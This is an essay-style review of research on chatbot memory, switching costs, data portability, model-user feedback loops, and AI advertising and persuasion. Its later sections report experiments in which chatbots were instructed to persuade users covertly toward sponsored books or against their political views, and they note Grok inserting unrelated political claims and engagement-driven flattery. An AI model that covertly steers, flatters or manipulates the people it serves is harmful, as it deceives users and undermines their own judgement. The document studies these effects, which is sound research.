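Memory improves answers when it contains what the current question needs. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about 100 legal contracts. Replacing the passage that held the answer with unrelated text lowered the quality score by 0.22, and replacing it with a summary lowered it by almost as much (0.21). Shortening the irrelevant parts made hardly any difference. The experiment wasn't about consumer memory, but it suggests that a few exact details matter much more than the amount a company has stored.

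### Courting new users and charging settled ones

A switching cost is what a user loses, in effort, data or feeling, by moving to a rival. Economists often study it using models with two periods. Companies compete for new users in the first period and can take advantage of settled users in the second.

Suppose two companies sell equally good chatbots, and each user costs 5 per period to serve. By the second period, switching to the other company would cost a user 6. The rival would offer her its chatbot for 5, so her current company can charge her up to 11 without losing her, a profit of up to 6. Both companies foresee this, so in the first period each is willing to lose up to 6 to win her.

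| Cost of switching | First-period price | Second-period price | Total she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 6, if companies can pay people to join | −1 | 11 | 10 |
| 6, if the price can't go below zero | 0 | 11 | 11 |

In the first three rows, the user receives up front everything she later overpays. In the last row, the company keeps a profit of 1 because it can't charge less than zero. It might still spend that money on attracting her in other ways, such as higher usage limits or a more likeable chatbot. In the second period, it can collect its 6 through advertising, tighter limits or less effort on quality, as well as through the price.

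A company can treat its settled users badly only if it can distinguish them from new ones or doesn't need new ones. Suppose it has 100 settled users and can earn $6 from each, but newcomers will join only if it takes no more than $2 from every user. With 300 potential newcomers, it earns $800 by taking $2 from everyone, compared with $600 by exploiting the settled users alone. With 100 potential newcomers, taking $2 from everyone earns only $400. Market growth therefore protects settled users, but less so as it slows.

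Companies generally offer the same model to new and established users, which also protects the established ones. But prices, usage limits and advertisements can differ between accounts, and a long stored history is a good indication that a user won't leave easily.

### Lock-in and easy switching

In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) predicts that memory will lock users in more firmly than any earlier software did. He argues that an assistant's value grows faster than the amount it has stored about a person, because each new fact can combine with the others. Switching would feel like a "cognitive amputation". *The Future of Personal AI* similarly argues that a lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time, not just from having many users.

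Neither work measures how hard it is for users to leave. Brcic lists this as future research and suggests recording how long people take to become as productive on a new platform as they were on the old one, and how well a product keeps its users when it has memory and when it doesn't.

The donated ChatGPT data suggest that saved facts alone aren't much of a barrier to switching. Each participant had held at least 100 conversations, yet those with any saved memories averaged about 32. Someone could retype these in under 11 minutes, at 20 seconds each. Many facts about a person also overlap or never become relevant, so the value of memory may well level off. But retrieval from past chats is harder to replace, because users can't easily predict which old conversation they will need.

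Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes saved context as the main obstacle to switching, but points out that chatbots work perfectly well without it. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* says people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history. Both are reporters' judgements. Many people regularly use several assistants, which shows that starting with a second one is easy for them, but someone can use Gemini every week and still depend on ChatGPT for everything that needs background.

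Both views can therefore be right about different uses. The bookkeeper can calculate late-payment interest with any assistant, since she types in everything it needs. Her letters are a little harder to move because a new assistant has to learn her style, though a page of instructions and three old letters would probably be enough. A two-year dispute with a client, spread over dozens of chats and connected to her email, would be much harder to move. Her companion is a separate case, because she would miss the character itself.

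A person who uses two assistants may still build up more memory in one than in the other. If she writes nine letters out of ten with ChatGPT, it collects most of the useful context, and that gives her a reason to write the tenth there too. Some of the people Pyo and colleagues interviewed stayed with a familiar model for this reason.

### Moving a memory to a rival

In 2026 several companies made it easier for users to bring context from other assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a method that is mostly copying and pasting. The user gives her old chatbot a prepared request to list every stored memory and "any context you've learned about me from past conversations". She pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries she can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details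 unrelated to work.

Google's *Make the switch* (March 2026) describes how Gemini can similarly import preferences, relationships and personal context. Users can also upload their whole chat history as a ZIP file, then search it and continue old conversations. Google accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes but can't import project files. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also imports chat files.

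Moving to ChatGPT takes more work. According to *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese guide from September, a Claude user has to export her conversations, have Claude condense them into a file, upload it to ChatGPT and ask ChatGPT to save the useful parts. ChatGPT's desktop app can import skills (reusable sets of instructions) and work settings, but neither assistant can directly import complete chat histories from the other.

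The theory of switching costs would predict this pattern. A company with fewer users benefits most from an import tool because it has more users to gain, while the market leader has more to lose. If portability becomes common, companies will also have less reason to offer newcomers good deals. In the table, reducing the switching cost from 6 to 2 lowers the later price from 11 to 7 but raises the first price from 0 to 3.

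So far, companies have designed these transfers separately. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which promotes portability, has written a common format for exported conversations, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), DTI welcomes new tools but worries that companies will go back to using people's data to keep them from switching.

Users also need a way to move only part of their history. The Center for Democracy and Technology's free tool, Selective Memory, flags possibly sensitive conversations in an exported file so that the user can remove them. It runs on the user's own device but requires installing Python first. Choosing what to move matters, Tech and Social Cohesion notes, because whatever a user transfers comes under the new company's terms, including its rules on training AI with user data.

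### What portability rights cover

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two relevant rights. The right of access entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study exercised this right. The right to data portability lets people receive data in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company. It covers only data that the person "provided", and only when the company processes that data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

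EU data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include data from observing a person's use of a service, but not the company's inferences about that person. The bookkeeper's messages would qualify. ChatGPT's note that she "prefers confrontation", inferred from those messages, probably wouldn't, though she could still ask to see it under the right of access. The law also doesn't require Google or Anthropic to accept an imported file or make good use of it.

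Anthropic's import request goes further than this legal minimum, since it covers what the old chatbot has "learned" as well as what the user said. This is convenient for the user, but it transfers the old chatbot's interpretations along with the facts.

### Whose picture of the user moves

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used a language model to check ChatGPT's saved memories against what users had written. The model judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically from the conversation. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some of the apparently unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the judging model couldn't see.

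At these rates, a typical set of 32 memories would contain about four inferences and three entries with little or no support. Importing them would probably make them seem more certain, because the new assistant receives a list of statements about the user without the conversations that would show which ones were guesses.

An accurate memory can also carry one assistant's influence over to another. Suppose ChatGPT has gradually made the bookkeeper keener on harsh letters and has correctly recorded that preference. In the earlier illustration, two systems moved her taste from 0.2 to 0.59 in ten weeks. If she then used only a new assistant that wrote letters at her original 0.2, her taste would fall to 0.34 in another ten weeks. If an imported profile led the new assistant to write at 0.59 from the start, her taste would stay at 0.59.

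Switching without importing the old assistant's memory can therefore undo some of its influence, much as moving to a new town lets people stop being who their neighbours expect. Dorri and Zwick make a related point about human relationships, where both sides forget much of the past, which leaves room for forgiveness and change. But a blank start also has drawbacks, especially if the new assistant doesn't know about something important, such as an allergy. Nor is it neutral, because the new assistant has its own habits.

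The prompt in 蘇's guide includes a partial remedy. In it, the user tells Claude to record only decisions she clearly agreed to, and not to present its own suggestions as her decisions. She also asks for dates and a list of contradictions. These instructions could filter out a plan that Claude proposed and she never accepted, but not a preference that she sincerely holds because of Claude. No published study appears to have compared people who switched with and without importing their memories, so the effect of importing them on people's preferences is an inference.

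### Other routes between rival models

A chat history contains the old chatbot's answers as well as the user's messages, so importing one gives the new model text written by a rival. Users do the same on a smaller scale when they paste an answer from ChatGPT into Gemini. One assistant can also influence another through training data, without any user deliberately transferring text. Researchers have measured some steps in each of these routes, but not a whole route from start to finish.

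| Route | What studies have measured | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Users paste answers across | Some users do this regularly | How much it changes the second model's advice |
| Users whom one model has influenced supply data to another | Users' messages became less varied around model updates | That training on users' data caused this, and that it happens between rivals |
| Model output spreads through public text and speech | Words that chatbots overuse have become more common | How much this changes rivals' later models |
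| Developers train on rivals' answers | Different companies' models give similar answers | How much of the similarity comes from such training |

### Influenced users as a source of training data

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model learns people's opinions and repeats them, and people take the repetition as confirmation. Suppose the bookkeeper and many others believe that court claims take ten weeks. ChatGPT learns this from them and repeats it to her. She becomes more confident, although the answer partly consists of her own earlier opinion. If ChatGPT then learns from her greater confidence, everyone counts the same evidence again.

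In the paper's mathematical model, everybody estimates an unknown number from their own imperfect measurements and from the chatbot's opinion. With *n* users, the group settles on a false answer if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, everyone's estimate eventually approaches the truth.

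Qiu and colleagues analyse one chatbot, but their general theorem covers any pattern of trust, so it can also describe rivals. Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.12. A single chatbot gives 1.44, which is above the threshold. If two chatbots have 50 separate users each, each group has 0.72 and avoids the trap. If everyone uses both and trusts each as much as they would a single chatbot, the figure is 2.88. If they divide that trust between the two, it is 1.44 again. In this model, competition protects users by keeping them in separate groups, and using both chatbots removes that protection.

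These numbers don't apply directly to real products. With hundreds of millions of users, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight in larger groups. The model also leaves out fact-checking and the other sources chatbots learn from.

The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people started with opinions taken from Reddit debates and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had no information except their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This shows how the loop could work, but nobody in the simulation received new evidence that might have stopped it.

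The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a site that offered access to OpenAI's models. The study measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. But the trend turned downward at all three model updates that could be examined. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, though only two results were statistically significant.

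Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. An update might attract different tasks, for example, or people might learn to phrase requests in a standard way. The data also cover only one company's models, so they can't show one company's influence on another's training.

### Chatbots' words in human speech and writing

Vocabulary provides the clearest evidence that model output reaches people and public text. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". It estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had previously followed a similar trend. In conversational science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with an uncertainty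 range of 22% to 63%.

Use of "delve" later fell, around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and people began to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing. Speakers may have started to avoid it, or they may have heard it less often from newer models. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. People might therefore resist an influence once they recognize it, but keep habits that are less noticeable.

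The pattern extends to writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words GPT-4.1 overuses had become more common in news text, while comparable words had not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. It also links the overused words to training on human preferences. If that is right, a preference for certain words that raters or users expressed in one company's training can reach people who have never used its product.

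The size of the change depends on what one counts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that slightly over a thousand of the tens of millions of different words in its dataset were affected, and concluded that scientific vocabulary is largely unchanged. But most of those millions of words must be very rare, so the share of affected words is a poor measure of how different a typical page looks.

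A change in word use also doesn't establish a change in preferences. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that most existing evidence concerns word frequencies, and that evidence for deeper effects is either missing or limited to single experimental sessions. Developers who collect recent web text will almost certainly take in some of a rival's output, but nobody has yet measured how much this changes their models' advice.

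### Similar answers from rival models

If models learn from the same sources and from each other, their answers should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They compared the meanings of the answers using software that turns text into lists of numbers. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

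These percentages are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question typically score 70% to 72% even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 80%. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither paper compared the models with people answering the same questions.

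Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Prompting could make the answers more diverse, so a user who wants something unusual can often get it if she asks for it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

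Such a close match suggests a common source but doesn't identify it. The companies may have used the same web data, hired raters with similar tastes, or trained on one another's answers. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from model-written text as possible explanations and leave the cause open. A better test would follow models over time. Copying would be the likely cause if a new phrase or mistake appeared in one company's model and then in its rivals' next models, but not in those of rivals that had excluded that company's output from training.

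Switching is also easier between similar assistants. If Gemini already writes much like ChatGPT, the bookkeeper has less to get used to. But she also has less to gain, because Gemini may give her much the same advice, especially after she has imported ChatGPT's notes.

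## Persuasion and advertising in conversation

Whether ChatGPT and Gemini give the bookkeeper similar advice matters only if their advice can change her mind. Suppose she wants invoicing software for the firm. A recommender can put one product at the top of a list and leave her to read the description, while a chatbot can explain why that product suits a small building firm. If she objects to the price, the chatbot can work out how many late payments the software would have to prevent to pay for itself. It can also dismiss a cheaper product in one dull sentence, or leave out one that she could have found by scrolling down a ranked list.

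A company may intend its AI to influence users because it or an advertiser wants them to buy a certain product or hold a certain view. Influence can also be a by-product of maximizing use. For example, rewarding answers that bring people back can also produce flattery. Intended influence pushes all users towards the same product or opinion, whereas maximizing use pushes each user towards whatever will bring them back, so two users who disagree may both be told they are right. An outsider can partly distinguish the two by posing as users with opposite views and asking the same question.

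### Sponsored books in a search engine and a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) directly compared ranking with conversation. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive afterward from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

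| Version | Participants who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

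(Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

The chat format made no clear difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade accounted for nearly all of the effect. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. The five models didn't differ significantly, so a rival's model given the same instruction would probably have been no safer for a participant.

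The persuading chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, but adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly best predicted that a user would choose a sponsored one. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that underselling the alternatives may work better than overselling the product.

The stakes were low, since participants could exchange their book for $1 and about two thirds did. Most were therefore choosing among books they valued at less than a dollar, and such choices are probably easy to sway. People who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. After learning about the steering, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. The researchers also barred participants from using other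 AI and asked them not to look the books up online, so the experiment can't show how well the persuasion would hold up if people could also ask a rival assistant.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than expert debaters. In the first three experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Relative to a chat about a neutral subject, ordinary people shifted their partner's rating by 4.7 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the policies and prepared for about eight hours.

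Most of the debaters then came back to train against the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Accuracy mattered less, because people could barely tell when their partner was saying false things.

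In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, they gave 21.3 pence more on average than after a neutral chat. Eighteen professional canvassers raised the average by 6.6 pence. Their firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, though the canvassers may be better in person than in a text chat.

The AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

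### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in paid studies will sit through a 14-minute argument about policy, but few people open ChatGPT to have one. To test how much a chatbot can persuade people in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from three US states for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants who already used AI brought a profile written by their old assistant, much as people can now do with the import tools that companies offer. After a month of getting used to the new assistant, 3,160 participants entered one of three groups for eight weeks.

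In the covert group, the assistant had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and even the top of its margin of error, 0.069, is a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

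One reason is that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of the group had not encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues then put an economic news story and suggested economic topics on everybody's home screen, as a recommender system would, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

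But the rarity of the argument explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the argument because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A weaker effect from shorter remarks fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims.

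The timing of the measurements probably widens the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect in the same survey, minutes after it happened, but a covert remark could be weeks old when they measured its effect. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 within a year.

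Velez and colleagues also report no larger effect among people whose earlier conversations would have offered more openings for persuasion. The top third on this measure averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78. However, if every such conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for this experiment to detect. The weekly surveys showed no upward trend either, but they can't rule out an effect that builds up slowly over years.

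### What covert persuasion costs a company

Compared with people who used the unmodified assistant, the covert group rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their use didn't fall measurably, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. In a real market, some might have moved to another assistant.

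A cruder attempt at persuasion would be easier to notice. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Preference training should also discourage open political argument. The researchers replayed 437 opening messages from the covert group with the instruction to persuade openly, and a reward model scored the covert answers 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Competition and training on user signals therefore both make it harder for a company to push its political views openly on users.

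Flattery faces fewer of these obstacles. A chatbot can flatter someone in a conversation on any subject, and flattery pushes people in a direction they already lean, whereas the covert assistant argued against their leanings.

It is less clear how far a push in that direction can move someone. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots told to weaken people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while chatbots told to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that a validating chatbot made people more certain. The chatbots' different instructions may explain the conflict.

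The covert experiment also gives little evidence about subjects that users raise often. Basic income rarely comes up, but the bookkeeper asks about late-paying clients every week, so an assistant that leans towards harsh letters has many chances to influence her. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to her case. During the first month, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it either favourably or with its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the covert effect and less than half the effect of the open conversation, although the questions differed.

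Few conversations with chatbots are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections, showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. People ask chatbots what to buy without any encouragement, so a company that wants to influence purchases has much less trouble with a lack of relevant conversations, the problem that made the covert assistant fail.

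### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, ten weeks after the code red that had postponed them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. The system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. The ads are labeled and separate from the answer. OpenAI says they never influence what ChatGPT writes, and that advertisers can't see anyone's conversations. At launch, it also kept ads out of conversations about subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

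OpenAI's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so that is at most about a dollar per user per year. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a goal of $100 billion by 2030, a hundred times the August rate. OpenAI can't reach that goal by adding users alone, so it will need to show people more ads or make each ad more effective.

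In most campaigns, advertisers already pay for clicks or results rather than views, so OpenAI gains from recognizing when someone is close to a decision. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model uses several messages to infer what a user wants before an auction determines which ad appears.

A labelled ad beside an independent answer resembles the neutral chatbot that hardly changed what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. But OpenAI has started to test a format closer to their persuading chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. In the experiment, labels did little to protect people from a chatbot that argued for a product. Someone who clicks an ad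 may be more careful, though, because she has chosen to talk to a seller, while the participants had one chatbot that acted as both adviser and seller.

OpenAI says its measures of trust have not fallen since the launch, but its announcements don't give the figures. Outsiders could check part of the promise about independent answers by sending the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, as long as both accounts used the same model.

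### The companies that have held back

Anthropic has refused to put ads in Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the likely causes, while one with ads would have a reason to look for a chance to sell the user something. Anthropic objects even to ads that are kept separate from the answers, because they would reward the company when people spend more time with Claude and return often, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company depends on the income.

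Ichihashi and Kim's model partly supports this argument about incentives, though in the model free products can still leave users better off than paid ones. OpenAI similarly argues that ads pay for better access for people who don't subscribe, who make up most of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic, which earns its money from businesses and subscribers, accepts that other companies might reasonably choose to run ads. It hasn't committed to refusing ads permanently, and promises only to explain its reasons if it changes course.

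Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The listing describes matching ads to the context of several messages. If Google goes ahead, the two most widely used assistants will both carry advertising, and people who dislike it will have fewer alternatives.

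### When two assistants push the same person

In the studies by Salvi, Hackenburg, Velez and their colleagues, each participant dealt with only one AI persuader on any question, so the results can't show what happens when rival assistants try to persuade the same person. Political scientists have studied competing messages for longer, though not from chatbots.

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people about issues such as whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. People who heard the issue described only as a matter of free speech, or only as a matter of public safety, tended to move towards that side. Those who heard both descriptions gave answers closer to their own values. This suggests that opposing assistants could protect the bookkeeper by helping her decide according to her own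 values.

The protection depends on both sides making a good case. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that a strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. If this holds for chatbots, the assistant she uses most won't always have the most influence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four companies in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models differed in persuasiveness, with Claude models the most persuasive.

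The order of the messages also matters. In a later paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

A rough calculation shows that equal and opposite pushes don't quite cancel, because the earlier one has partly faded. Suppose one conversation moves the bookkeeper 10 points towards or away from taking a client to court, and 60% of the effect remains after three weeks, as in the social media test. If ChatGPT argues for suing and Gemini argues against it three weeks later, she ends up 4 points less keen than when she started (6 − 10). If both argue for suing, she ends up 16 points keener instead of 20.

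Chance also affects which covert remarks a user hears. Suppose ChatGPT quietly favours basic income, Gemini quietly opposes it, and two such remarks reach her in eight weeks, close to the average in the covert experiment. If she uses both assistants equally, there is a 50% chance that both remarks come from the same one. If she uses ChatGPT three times as often, the chance rises to about 63%, and when both do come from the same assistant, it is nearly always ChatGPT. The effects of the opposing remarks could cancel out in the average opinion of all users even though many individuals hear only one side.

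Rival AI companies can also promote the same product to a user without coordinating. An invoicing company could buy ads in both ChatGPT and Gemini, if Google introduces them there, and the bookkeeper would see its product in each. Clear labels would show her that someone had paid for the ads. But if she forgot the labels, or talked to a sponsored agent in one app and saw an ordinary ad in the other, she might mistake one company's advertising for two separate recommendations.

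Companies could also influence such contests by deciding what their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides in a dispute use the best AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it. Competition limits this power if a campaign that one company turns away can use another's equally persuasive model, but not if the leading companies all refuse to argue for the same positions or if one company's model is far more persuasive than the rest.

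## Whether consulting several assistants protects the user

When ChatGPT and Gemini push the bookkeeper in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove the much stronger result that, under certain conditions, a user who can choose among several self-interested assistants does almost as well as she would with a single assistant whose goals exactly matched hers. The result doesn't require any company to mean well, which makes it the strongest theoretical case that competition protects users.

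### Advice from someone with an interest

The theorem builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their model, an adviser knows something a decision-maker doesn't and wants her to act in a certain way. The adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation. The decision-maker knows the rule, so she draws the right conclusion from each message and does what is best for her.

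Collina and colleagues give a courtroom example. A judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. A defence lawyer knows which defendants are guilty and wants acquittals. If the lawyer says nothing, the judge convicts everybody. The lawyer does best by calling all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. Half of the defendants called innocent then really are, and the judge acquits them because she acquits when the odds are even. She averages 5/3 points, the same as if she ignored the lawyer and convicted everybody.

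A single self-interested adviser can be a little more useful than that. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI whose objective is to get her to answer yes as often as possible. If the correct answers are unrelated to each other, the advice doesn't improve her score. If they are related, she can get at most 50% more right than she would alone.

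Gentzkow and Kamenica later studied several advisers and found conditions under which competition reveals at least as much as collusion would. Suppose a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer both advise a judge. If both reveal everything, neither can hide anything by changing only their own disclosure rule, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. But in some settings there are also equilibria in which every adviser keeps quiet, so it is harder to show that the user does well in every equilibrium.

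A second adviser doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each lawyer acts as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge convicts by default, and the defence lawyer keeps the old rule, so the judge still gets 5/3 points. But a prosecutor who takes the defence lawyer into account gains by exposing the guilty defendants, and the judge then gets the full 2 points. In this example, the second adviser helps the judge only because the advisers react to each other.

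### The market alignment condition

The theorem assumes that some weighted average of the companies' goals comes close to the user's own goal. For every action *a* and every state of the world *y*:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

- *u*(a, y) is how good action *a* is for the user in state *y*, from 0 to 1. The action could be taking a certain drug, and the state could be what is wrong with her.
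- *Uᵢ*(a, y) is how good the same action is for company *i*, and *k* is the number of companies.
- *wᵢ* is the weight on company *i*. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. They only have to exist, so nobody needs to know or calculate them.
- *c* is a constant that raises or lowers every option equally.
- *ε* is the largest error that remains.

In one of the paper's examples, drug companies sponsor the AI models that advise a doctor. Invented numbers show how their interests can cancel. Three assistants each value a drug at its true worth to the patient, and add 0.3 if their own sponsor makes it:

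| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the patient | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Worth to A's assistant | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Worth to B's assistant | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Worth to C's assistant | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Equal average of the three | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Each assistant prefers its own sponsor's drug, so two of the three favour the wrong one. Averaging the three raises every drug by 0.1, so the ranking matches the patient's. Subtracting 0.1 from every drug makes the average equal to the patient's own values, so ε is zero.

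### Three ways of using the assistants

Collina and colleagues compare the user's result with what she would get from one perfectly aligned assistant. They prove guarantees for three kinds of user.

A user who consults every assistant before each decision, and draws the right conclusions, loses at most 2ε compared with the perfect assistant, where ε is the most that a weighted average of the companies' goals differs from her own. This holds in every equilibrium, provided that the perfect assistant could have led her to her best action. Any company could switch to behaving like the perfect assistant, and she would then act the same way whichever company had switched. In equilibrium no company wants to switch, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the perfect one. The current outcome therefore also does at least as well by the weighted average of their goals. Since that average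 can differ from the user's goal by up to ε for each of the two outcomes, she loses at most 2ε.

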